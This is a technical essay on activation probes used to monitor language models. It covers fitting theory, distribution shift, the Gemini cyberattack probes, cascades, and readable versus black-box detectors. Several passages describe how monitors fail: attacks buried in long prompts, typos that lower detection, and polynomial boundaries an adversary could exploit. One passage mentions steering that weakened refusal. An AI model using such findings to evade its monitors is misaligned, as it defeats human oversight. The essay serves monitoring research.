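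If the activations are correlated, the methods' directions also differ in meaning. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = s + z and x₂ = z. The top eigenvector for the ideal detector is proportional to the detector's weights, (1, −1), while the mean difference is proportional to the pattern, (1, 0). An RFM therefore returns a direction for detecting the concept, and directions of this kind often steered less well in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

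Beaglehole and colleagues had more success steering with RFM directions. In the earlier version of their study, they used directions from the same five methods to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B translate Python programs into JavaScript, and had GPT-4o rate the results from 1 to 5. RFM directions received the best ratings overall. The two regression methods also beat the mean difference and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers tested 15 of the top-rated programs by hand. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did after they removed an extra brace. For translation into Mandarin Chinese, German and Spanish, all five methods received similar ratings.

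The results in *Science* cover more concepts. UC San Diego reports that steering improved translation from Python to C++ and worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. It also reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers also got a model to give instructions for using cocaine by weakening the concept of refusal. They could not test closed models such as Claude.

Beaglehole and colleagues are surprised that a direction found by classification can steer a model. English and Chinese texts are easy to tell apart, but that doesn't explain why adding one vector at each layer should make a model translate between the two languages. They regard the connection between detection and steering as a fundamental open question.

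Successful steering is also weaker evidence for a concept direction than it may seem. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. If each direction stood for one concept, scaling up a vector would strengthen its concept, and adding two vectors would produce both of their concepts.

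The experiments show that a vector can steer a model toward a task without representing that task alone. They don't show that RFM directions behave the same way, because Hewitt trained these vectors to steer, whereas an RFM direction comes from a detector. To claim that an RFM direction represents "conspiracy theorist", a researcher would at least have to test it at several strengths and in combination with other directions.

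## Do the hardness results bind the probes people train?

The available evidence suggests that the usual fitting methods rarely lose much accuracy by missing good halfspaces in real activations, so the hardness results are little reason to abandon linear probes. Many probes have too few training examples for the hard problem to arise, and some with plenty of examples are already so accurate that a better search could hardly improve them. Moving a probe to a new kind of data usually reduces its accuracy far more than an imperfect search does.

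### More dimensions than examples

The hard problem is to find a good halfspace when none classifies every example correctly. With d + 1 examples in d dimensions, a perfect halfspace exists whenever the activation vectors are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a hyperplane (in the plane, no three lie on a line). A linear probe has d weights and a threshold, so requiring its score to be exactly 1 or −1 at each of the d + 1 points gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. These have a solution whatever the labels are. With d = 4,096, some linear probe correctly classifies 4,097 such prompts even if the labels are random.

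Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out what happens beyond that number. For N points in general position, the number of labelings that a halfspace can match is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)].

Four points in the plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings, the same count as for two yes/no features. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. A labeling of the old points extends in two ways if a hyperplane that produces it can pass through the new point, and in one way otherwise. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one dimension, so the count for N + 1 points is the count for N points plus the count for N points in one dimension fewer.

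Exactly half of all labelings are separable when there are two points per adjustable weight. Cover proposed this number of points as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. The separable fraction drops sharply around it. For d = 4,096, all but about 4 in a million labelings are separable with 7,800 points, half with 8,194, and only about 6 in a million with 8,600.

Many probe datasets are well below this capacity. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used at most 3,000 training examples for each behavior, with activation vectors of length 4,096. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) used between 10 and 590 examples, with vectors of length 5,376. For training sets of this size, linear programming can quickly find a halfspace that classifies every example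 correctly, so the hardness theorems don't make them hard to fit.

The difficulty is generalization. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training data but put the new point on different sides. With 3,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new prompt in general position is ambiguous, because we could add it to the training set with either label and the 3,001 points would still be separable. Perfect training accuracy alone is therefore no reason to trust the probe on that prompt. If all separable labelings are equally likely, Cover's formula implies that reducing the share of ambiguous new points to 10% takes about 11 examples per weight, or about 45,000 examples for d = 4,096.

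Real concepts are easier than this. Points of the same category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the categories. Both help in practice, and Cover deliberately left them out. Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best scores with 80 examples.

The agnostic problem becomes serious when examples far outnumber dimensions. For N points in general position, some halfspace classifies at least (N + d)/2 of them correctly. One can be found by passing a hyperplane through any d of the points, labeling its sides so that at least half of the others are right, and then tilting it slightly to put the d points on their correct sides. So the case in the theorem of Feldman and colleagues, where no halfspace exceeds 51%, requires at least 50 examples per dimension, or 204,800 for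 d = 4,096. WildGuardMix has 86,800 training prompts, or about 21 per dimension, which is too few for that extreme case but far more than a halfspace's capacity of two examples per weight. A learner facing some wrong labels therefore has to choose which examples to misclassify.

### What logistic regression minimizes

Logistic regression minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−ys)), where s is the probe's score and y is the label, rather than trying to make that choice optimally. This loss is convex, so minimizing it is easy, but the loss from a mistake grows the farther the score is on the wrong side. A few mistakes far from the boundary can therefore outweigh many near it.

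Suppose a probe uses a single activation x, with 90 positive examples at x = 1 and 10 negative examples at x = 50. Its score is wx and its threshold is fixed at 0, so only the sign of w affects its decisions. Any positive w labels every example positive and errs on 10% of the data. But raising w slightly from 0 reduces the total logistic loss on the positive examples at a rate of 90 × 1 × ½ = 45 and increases it on the negative examples at a rate of 10 × 50 × ½ = 250. Logistic regression therefore lowers w to about −0.046, which labels every example negative and errs on 90% of the data.

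This failure is easy to repair by fitting the threshold too, since logistic regression can then put it between 1 and 50 and make no mistakes. Standardizing the data also works. Bajwa and Poesio fitted most of their logistic probes with the threshold fixed at zero, but they first standardized each activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the example, that moves the positives to −0.33 and the negatives to 3, on opposite sides of zero.

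Neither repair helps with an example from Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*. With numbers filled in, it has four groups:

- 45 positive examples at 0.01 and 45 negative examples at −0.01;
- 5 negative examples at 1 and 5 positive examples at −1.

A positive weight with the threshold at zero misclassifies only the ten distant examples. But each of those pulls on the weight 100 times as hard as a near one, so their total pull is 10, against 0.9 from the near examples. Logistic regression therefore produces a negative weight and misclassifies 90% of the examples. Ben-David and colleagues show that the minimizer of any convex loss can fail like this for any nonzero OPT, however small.

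A margin limits how large the error can be. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some halfspace classifies all but 1% of them correctly with a margin of 0.1. Minimizing the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), then guarantees an error of at most 11%. No convex loss can guarantee less than half of that.

### Logistic regression on well-behaved data

These examples depend on a few points lying much farther out than the rest. Theorists exclude such data by assuming the inputs are well-behaved, which roughly means that they vary equally in every direction and that their density in any two-dimensional projection is neither too concentrated nor close to zero near the center. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions qualify once suitably scaled. The results below concern halfspaces through the origin.

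Logistic regression was already known to reach an error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, on well-behaved data with light tails. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) proved that this bound cannot be improved in general. They constructed a distribution in the plane on which logistic regression misclassifies at least a √OPT/(60π) fraction of points, even with unlimited data. Two small patches of wrong labels keep the weights from growing large, so correctly labeled points near the boundary still affect the fit. An uneven strip of these points tilts the hyperplane by an angle of order √OPT.

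Because of its small constant, the bound √OPT/(60π) is larger than OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. The theorem establishes how the error scales as OPT shrinks, but it doesn't prove a noticeable loss at the error rates typical of probes.

The bad distribution also has sharp edges. If the density changes smoothly with direction and the tails are light, Ji and colleagues show that logistic regression has an error of order OPT·log(1/OPT), with further logarithmic factors for some densities but none for Gaussian data. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) shows that flipping the labels of points far from the origin can force every convex loss to an error of order OPT·√log(1/OPT), even on Gaussian data. When OPT is 1%, the two factors are 4.6 and 2.1, before constants. Logistic regression can therefore have a higher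 error than the best halfspace on Gaussian data, but only by a modest factor if constants are ignored.

### Reaching a constant multiple of OPT

Two fairly simple methods remove even the logarithmic factor, at least for some data. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues replace the logistic loss with

1/(1 + exp(y(w·x)/σ)),

where w has length 1 and σ sets how gradual the curve is. No example can cost more than 1, however far away it is. In the example with 90 points at 1 and 10 at 50, σ = 0.5 gives a total loss of 20.7 for w = 1 and 79.3 for w = −1, so the method picks the right sign.

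This loss is not convex, so in general gradient descent could get stuck. But they proved that, for well-behaved data and a suitable σ, the slope is close to zero only near the best weight vector or its opposite. Gradient descent therefore reaches an error of at most C·OPT + ε for some constant C.

Ji and colleagues instead add a second stage to logistic regression. The first stage gives a direction v whose angle to the best one is of order √OPT. The second stage runs the perceptron algorithm, which changes the weights only when it misclassifies an example, while keeping w·v at least 1. Without that condition, the useless solution w = 0 would minimize the perceptron's loss. For bounded data, the error is again a constant multiple of OPT, plus ε. This method needs on the order of d/ε² examples, and the sigmoid method needs d/ε⁴. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, that is 41 million against 410 billion,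 ignoring constants and logarithms.

Both methods return a halfspace. Tikhonov and Vasilyan point out that the best algorithms with this weaker guarantee for Gaussian data are already proper, so someone content with a constant multiple of OPT has no computational reason to accept a polynomial. The guarantee is a poor guide to actual error rates, though. For Gaussian data, the proof for the sigmoid loss gives a constant in the billions. The method may do far better than that, but finding out would require testing it on real activations.

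### What a small gap between probes reveals

The measured gaps between linear and polynomial probes might show how much performance is lost in fitting. In the tests by Oldfield and colleagues, the polynomial probe's F1 score on WildGuardMix was at most 1.35 points above the linear probe's. For Gemma-3-27B, the scores imply that the linear probe made about 27 mistakes for every 100 harmful prompts it caught, and the polynomial probe made about 25.

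The difference in error between the two detectors is the sum of two quantities:

(linear probe's error − OPT) + (OPT − polynomial's error).

The linear probe's error minus the polynomial's is the sum of two quantities. The first is how far the linear probe's error exceeds OPT, the error of the best halfspace, because of imperfect fitting and limited data. The second is how far the polynomial's error falls below OPT, which is possible because the polynomial need not be a halfspace. This second quantity is negative if the polynomial does worse than the best halfspace. An experiment measures only the sum. If the linear probe errs on 10% of prompts and the polynomial on 9%, OPT could be 9.5%, making each quantity half a point. OPT could also be 3%, in which case both detectors missed a much better halfspace.

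The two detectors could plausibly fail together because Oldfield and colleagues built the polynomial on the trained linear probe, so it starts from the probe's direction even if that direction is poor. The 25 remaining mistakes could come from wrong labels, from structure that neither detector captures, or from a halfspace that neither found.

Linear and logistic regression both learn halfspaces, so nonlinear structure cannot explain the 22-point gap between them on AgentHarm. At least one of the two halfspaces was therefore far from the best available.

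A very low error is more informative than any gap. The error of the best halfspace, OPT, can't be negative, so a probe that errs on 1% of prompts can be at most one percentage point worse.

### The cost of new data

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious requests such as prompt injections and scams. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets, about 41 for each of the 4,096 activations they read from the model. Accuracy was above 99% when they split the prompts at random into training and test sets. It fell to between 77% and 81% for all five types of probe, including a linear probe and an MLP, when they held out a whole dataset for testing.

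So a better search could have raised the score on the random split by less than one point, while the new dataset lowered it by at least 18. A better algorithm would not have recovered those 18 points either. The random split shows that one halfspace can classify nearly all the prompts from the 29 datasets, though the average could hide a poor result on a small dataset. With one dataset missing, the remaining examples evidently did not contain enough information to identify that halfspace.

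Typos can also make a probe miss malicious prompts. When David and colleagues added about three typos to each prompt, the share of malicious prompts that the linear probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones. An MLP that averages over all tokens lost only 0.3 points. But when every second word had a typo, the MLP lost 16.8 points and the linear probe lost 6.9.

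Bajwa and Poesio found a similar drop for a different concept. They trained five probes on short synthetic prompts to recognize high-stakes situations, then tested them on 2,984 real conversations from the Anthropic-HH dataset. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Similar prompts | Anthropic-HH | Drop |
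|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.20 |
| Mean difference, all tokens | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.24 |

Every probe lost between 0.20 and 0.28, while the best and worst probes on the new data differ by only 0.09. The loss is worse for a monitor that can raise only a few false alarms. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes examples, the last probe in the table caught 94% of high-stakes examples among similar prompts but 7% on Anthropic-HH.

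The size of the drop depends on how different the new data are. On a test set in the same format as their training data, one deception probe lost 0.18 in accuracy and the others lost almost nothing. On role-playing scenarios, the probes lost 0.28 to 0.44. The model may matter too. Bajwa and Poesio note that McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored about 0.96 on Anthropic-HH with a 70-billion-parameter model, and suggest that scale explains the difference. Scale probably isn't the whole explanation, since McKenzie and colleagues compared two model sizes and found scores of 0.887 with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 with 70 billion.

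A probe's scores may fall on new data because the data carry less information about the target, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out, so falling scores alone don't show that the probe learned the wrong direction. Training a fresh probe on the new data can rule this out. Checkervarty did this for Gemma-3-27B on 14 test sets covering three concepts, and the fresh probes averaged about 0.98 for each concept. The four high-stakes sets, which include Anthropic-HH, averaged 0.981, so the Anthropic-HH score must be at least 0.92 even if the other three were perfect. These probes score each token linearly and then combine the scores, so they are close to linear, though not strictly halfspaces. The information about the target was therefore available in a simple form, at least in that model.

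The probes lacked the right kind of training data. In one test, Checkervarty trained probes on real examples of one kind and tested them on the other kinds within the same concept. The median score was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Within a single kind, a probe typically made half of its total improvement with 9 to 17 real examples. For a concept like instruction-following, an auditor would gain more from collecting more kinds of examples than from looking for a better optimizer.

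### A direct search for a better halfspace

None of these studies looked for a halfspace better than the one its fitting method returned. That would be the direct way to measure what the fitting loses, and current methods make it affordable:

1. Take a dataset with many more examples than dimensions, such as WildGuardMix. Set aside 10,000 prompts for the final comparison and another few thousand for choosing between candidates.
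2. Fit logistic regression as well as possible, with standardized activations, a free threshold and several strengths of penalty on the weights.
3. Look for halfspaces that make fewer mistakes. Minimize the sigmoid loss from many starting directions and with several values of σ, and run the two-stage method of Ji and colleagues.
4. Train a flexible detector, compute its gradient matrix, and search the space spanned by the logistic direction and the top two eigenvectors. This is a small version of the search that Tikhonov and Vasilyan use. At a spacing of one degree, there are only about 41,000 directions to try in three dimensions, and sorting the scores gives the best threshold for each.
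5. Pick the best candidate on the second set of prompts and compare it with logistic regression on the 10,000.

The prompts must be fresh because a search over 4,097 numbers for the fewest training mistakes can fit wrong labels by chance. If the two halfspaces disagree on 2% of the 10,000 prompts, the comparison can detect a difference of about 0.3 percentage points.

Suppose logistic regression misclassifies 10% of examples and the search finds a halfspace that misclassifies 7%. Logistic regression's error is then at least three percentage points above the best halfspace's, and a polynomial with 8% error would not be evidence of nonlinear structure. If the search finds nothing better, a better halfspace might still exist.

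Planted labels would help the researchers interpret a failed search. They could keep the real activations, choose a halfspace themselves, label every prompt by it and then flip 5% of the labels. The chosen halfspace then has 5% error, so OPT is at most 5%. They should repeat this with many directions, including ones along which the activations vary little, and with both random flips and flips concentrated far from the origin, which make convex losses fail on Gaussian data. If the search reliably gets close to 5% error on the planted labels, its failure on the real ones is fairly good evidence that no much better halfspace exists. If it often fails on the planted labels too, its failure on the real ones is uninformative.

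The same search could also help determine whether the losses on new data come from narrow training data or from the limits of a single halfspace. The auditor would run it on the synthetic prompts and Anthropic-HH together. If it found one halfspace that works on both, more varied training data could fix the probe. If it found only halfspaces that work on one or the other, and a test on the planted labels had shown that the search was strong enough, the auditor would have a reason to try two directions or a flexible detector.

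## Does oversight need a readable detector?

People who monitor language models make five claims for linear probes:

- They cost little to run.
- Their flags are accurate.
- An auditor can check the basis for each flag, because the score is a sum of known contributions.
- Engineers can use the probe's direction to intervene on the concept.
- A probe trained on one model still works on later versions.

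Giving up the single direction is a loss for oversight only if one of these claims depends on it.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested cost and accuracy under realistic conditions. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025. The training data consisted of about 3,200 mostly short prompts, and the nine test sets differed from it. Four contained harmless prompts, such as ordinary coding requests and questions about past security breaches. The other five contained attacks, including conversations that turn malicious only after several exchanges, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attacks hidden among up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

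Kramár and colleagues summarize each detector by a weighted average of its false-alarm and miss rates, rather than the share of prompts it gets wrong. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the most weight because almost all real prompts are harmless. They say they weight these false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks, but their published totals match a factor of 25.

The table shows four of their probes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when they prompted it to classify the same inputs.

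| Detector | Weighted test error | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

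Each probe scores every token and then combines the scores. The mean linear probe averages w·x over all tokens. The moving-average probe uses a linear probe trained in the same way, but keeps a running average of the scores that gives the latest token half the weight. It outputs the highest value the average reaches. The attention probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network and then takes a weighted average, with weights that also depend on the activations. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes such averages within windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest one.

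All of these probes take little compute. A detector has to be small for that, but it doesn't have to be linear. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model, and they found almost no difference in compute between linear and nonlinear probes. With d = 4,096, a linear probe needs about 4,100 multiplications per token, and a network with two layers of 100 units, the size they used, needs about 420,000. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, so even the nonlinear probe adds only about 0.005%. McKenzie and colleagues, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that their probes used about a millionth of the compute of medium-sized language models that performed about as well.

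### What the accuracy gap measures

Much of the fall from 6.18% to 2.64% comes from how the probes combine tokens rather than from nonlinearity. Suppose an attack takes up 1,000 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens and raises the score of each of those 1,000 by 20. The average over the whole prompt rises by only about 0.02, so a probe that averages will almost certainly miss the attack.

The moving-average probe also uses a single direction, but it missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, while the mean linear probe missed 99.1%. However, its score is a maximum, which is more likely to be high by accident on a long prompt. It wrongly flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security, which made its overall error the worst in the table.

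The attention probe and the selected probe use the same kind of neural network, so the difference between their error rates, 3.53% and 2.64%, also comes mainly from how they combine tokens. The selected probe's advantage depends entirely on the test set of long attacks. Without that set, the attention probe has the lower total error, at 2.0% against 2.6%.

Nonlinearity and the learned token weights may each explain part of the remaining gap between the linear and nonlinear probes. The main comparison can't separate the two effects because none of its 16 classifiers pairs a neural network with plain averaging. Oldfield and colleagues held the averaging fixed, and their polynomial gained at most 1.35 F1 points over a linear probe.

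The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. When Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 12 public datasets with another model, Gemma-2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81. Ordinary logistic regression had scored 0.94 in earlier work by others, and their attention probe scored 0.975. They attribute the linear probe's low score to training settings that they had tuned for probes at least ten times larger. If the same settings hurt the linear probe for Gemini, a single direction could achieve an error below 6.18%.

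They trained each probe from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. For the mean linear probe, the seed hardly mattered. The median seed had a test error of 6.4%, the chosen one 6.2% and the best one 6.1%. We would expect this from a convex loss. Because every run ends in nearly the same place, restarting the training can't expose a poor fit. For the attention probe, the corresponding errors were 3.8%, 3.5% and 1.8%. A validation set that better resembled the test data might therefore have let them pick a much better attention probe from those they had already trained.

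So accurate flags don't require a single direction, and the most accurate probes in this study don't use one. The study doesn't show how accurate a well-trained linear probe would be with a better way of combining tokens.

### Cascades

A monitor can also use a cascade, in which a probe handles the clear cases and a language model, which takes more compute, handles the rest. The cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends everything in between to the language model.

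Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A cascade can have a lower error than either of its parts because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Their paper gives two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest-error setting, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The advantage over Flash is uncertain because they chose the best thresholds using the test data and the confidence intervals overlap.

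They also prove that the lowest-error cascade never needs to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. This helps security, because an attacker could beat a randomized monitor by repeating a request until it got through.

Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial cascade needs no language model, though they suggest one could serve as a final stage. In either design, the first stage has to give clear cases extreme scores, which it can do without being readable. It also has to avoid confident mistakes, because an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the next stage. A cascade built on the mean linear probe would probably let most of the long attacks through.

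### The costs of a polynomial

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a polynomial with the full guarantee takes far more storage and evaluation time than a halfspace. The polynomial must be evaluated on every prompt, whereas a good halfspace has to be found only once.

Tikhonov and Vasilyan add that polynomial boundaries are less robust to an adversary. The cubic 1.24z − 0.19z³, for example, approximates a jump at z = 0 but changes sign at about ±2.55 as well as at zero. Only about 1% of Gaussian inputs lie beyond those points, so the extra boundaries hardly affect the average error, but an attacker can look for such inputs. Moving a prompt from z = 2.5 to z = 2.6 makes the concept slightly more pronounced, yet the cubic stops flagging the prompt, while the halfspace z ≥ 0 still flags it.

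The polynomials people train in practice are small enough to avoid most of the storage and computation that larger ones need. Their robustness is harder to predict, and linear probes aren't always more robust. In tests by David and colleagues, a few typos per prompt hurt a linear probe far more than an MLP, though heavier typos hurt the MLP more.

### Intervention and reuse

Steering needs a direction, but the direction doesn't have to come from the detector. Steering along the mean difference often works better than steering along the direction that detects best. Engineers can also use the gradient matrix to get a direction from a flexible detector. They can therefore use different tools for monitoring and intervention.

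Reusing a probe would save auditors from collecting labels and training a new one for every release. Tsatsos trained linear probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model. The training prompts for the probes came from XSTest, a collection that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

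Further training rotated the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts by 17° to 35°. But the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on kinds of XSTest prompt absent from their training data, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

If rotation were the only change and the two classes were round Gaussian clouds of equal size, a transferred probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the class separation, or 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may be in directions perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, where it can't affect the score.

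The angle also predicted poorly which probes would transfer well. Distillation rotated the mean difference by more than 30° in all four models, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.010. The largest change, a gain of 0.027 for one of the chat models, came with a rotation of only 17°. Directions for labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by roughly similar amounts. Tsatsos therefore advises auditors to measure transfer directly instead of inferring it from the angle.

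An auditor can use labeled prompts and the new model's activations to measure how well any detector transfers. Tsatsos tested only linear probes, and a detector that depends on many directions might be more sensitive to further training. That question is still open, but researchers could test it without reading the detector.

### A flaw that testing found

The transferred probes kept their accuracy, but they also kept a serious flaw, flagging many harmless requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos tested the probes on 1,319 such requests from OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the four original probes flagged 29% to 42% of them, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions with no alarming content, so a test on everyday requests would not have revealed the problem.

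The threshold didn't carry over to new data either. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes' lead over a classifier that sees only a prompt's text was also less consistent on OR-Bench. Their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's on XSTest, but on OR-Bench the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model.

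These probes are as readable as a detector of activations can be, since anyone can list all the weights and compute each activation's exact contribution to a flag. But no weight is labeled "alarming tone", and Tsatsos found the flaw by running the probes on well-chosen prompts. Comparing the weights with a direction for alarming language might also reveal the flaw, but finding that direction would take labeled prompts of the same kind, and the comparison would not show how many harmless requests the probes block.

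*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports another flaw found through testing, this time in probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behavior away, such as instructions or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

### The case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that reading a model can reveal flaws of this kind. In one example, a neural network for diagnosing x-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin says nobody could have overlooked this in an interpretable model.

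Rudin mainly criticizes the practice of deploying an uninterpretable model, or black box, and adding a second model to explain it. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the explanation agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. An interpretable model avoids this problem because users can read the model itself instead of a separate explanation.

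Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from a county in Florida, a rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict reoffending. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance far more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

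A readable model is sometimes less accurate than a black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate black box reached an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one smooth curve per input.

Rudin's argument carries over only partly to linear probes. Its examples have inputs with familiar meanings, such as age, and Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. A linear probe on 4,096 unnamed activations has far too many inputs, and they have no familiar meanings. The probe is interpretable in that its explanation is exact, but an auditor can't check that explanation against common sense as a judge could check the rule list. A probe on a few named features of a sparse autoencoder would come closer to what Rudin has in mind.

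The stricter of two rules Rudin considers for high-stakes decisions would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The hardness results make this rule difficult to enforce for linear probes. If a company's MLP probe errs on 8% of prompts and the best linear probe it has found errs on 10%, a linear probe with 8% error may still exist, and in general nobody can efficiently rule that out. Rudin describes the same ambiguity for rule lists and decision trees, where a poor result may be due to the algorithm or to the restriction on the model's form.

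The weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Companies could easily comply, but one that put little effort into its baseline could understate how accurate interpretable models can be. For example, reporting the linear probe that scored 0.81 where logistic regression had scored 0.94 would have made a black box look far more necessary than it was. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the data or letting outsiders submit linear probes.

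### The case for judging by performance

On the opposing view, a monitor needs only to predict well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and judging methods by their results on measurable tasks. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that a black box deserves more trust than a transparent model that does the job less well. It also cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model even though it performed worse. An auditor might likewise rely on a probe because its weights are visible, even when a black-box detector performs better.

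Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a more demanding version of this view, called computational reliabilism. On this account, we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm's inner workings and includes technical tests, sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts.

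Durán argues that high accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a detector's output. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photos, and it reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorized the photos. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. Showing which facial measurements it used wouldn't help, because the problem is the assumption that faces reveal criminality.

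A harmful-prompt detector can likewise pass its tests while relying on a bad assumption, such as that alarming words indicate harmful intent. Durán's standard would require tests on data from other sources, a comparison with a text-only classifier, attempts by outsiders to defeat the detector, and a defensible definition of "harmful". Both linear and nonlinear detectors can meet this standard.

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues, however, that reliability itself is harder to assess in a less interpretable model, because judging it involves comparing the model with plausible alternatives, and a complex model has many more variants to consider. The Gemini study gives some support to this. The mean linear probe's test error was nearly the same for every seed, but the attention probe's varied widely, so testing one attention probe reveals less about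 another. This is a reason to prefer the simpler detector when two perform equally well, and to test a flexible one more thoroughly.

Testing also requires someone who can tell whether a flag is right. A person can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, so an auditor can check a detector of such prompts by its results, whatever its form. Deception is harder to judge because the text alone may not show whether a model is deceiving its user. The blog post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that using probes without understanding the model only postpones the need to understand it until someone has to validate the probes. The post describes probes as highly reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, but concludes that evaluating them for internal deception will require advances in understanding how models work or in testing how they behave.

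Here, overseers would most like a reason they can check for each flag, but a single direction doesn't provide one. It shows exactly how much each activation contributes to the score, but those contributions look much the same whether the probe detects deception or only phrases that often accompany it.
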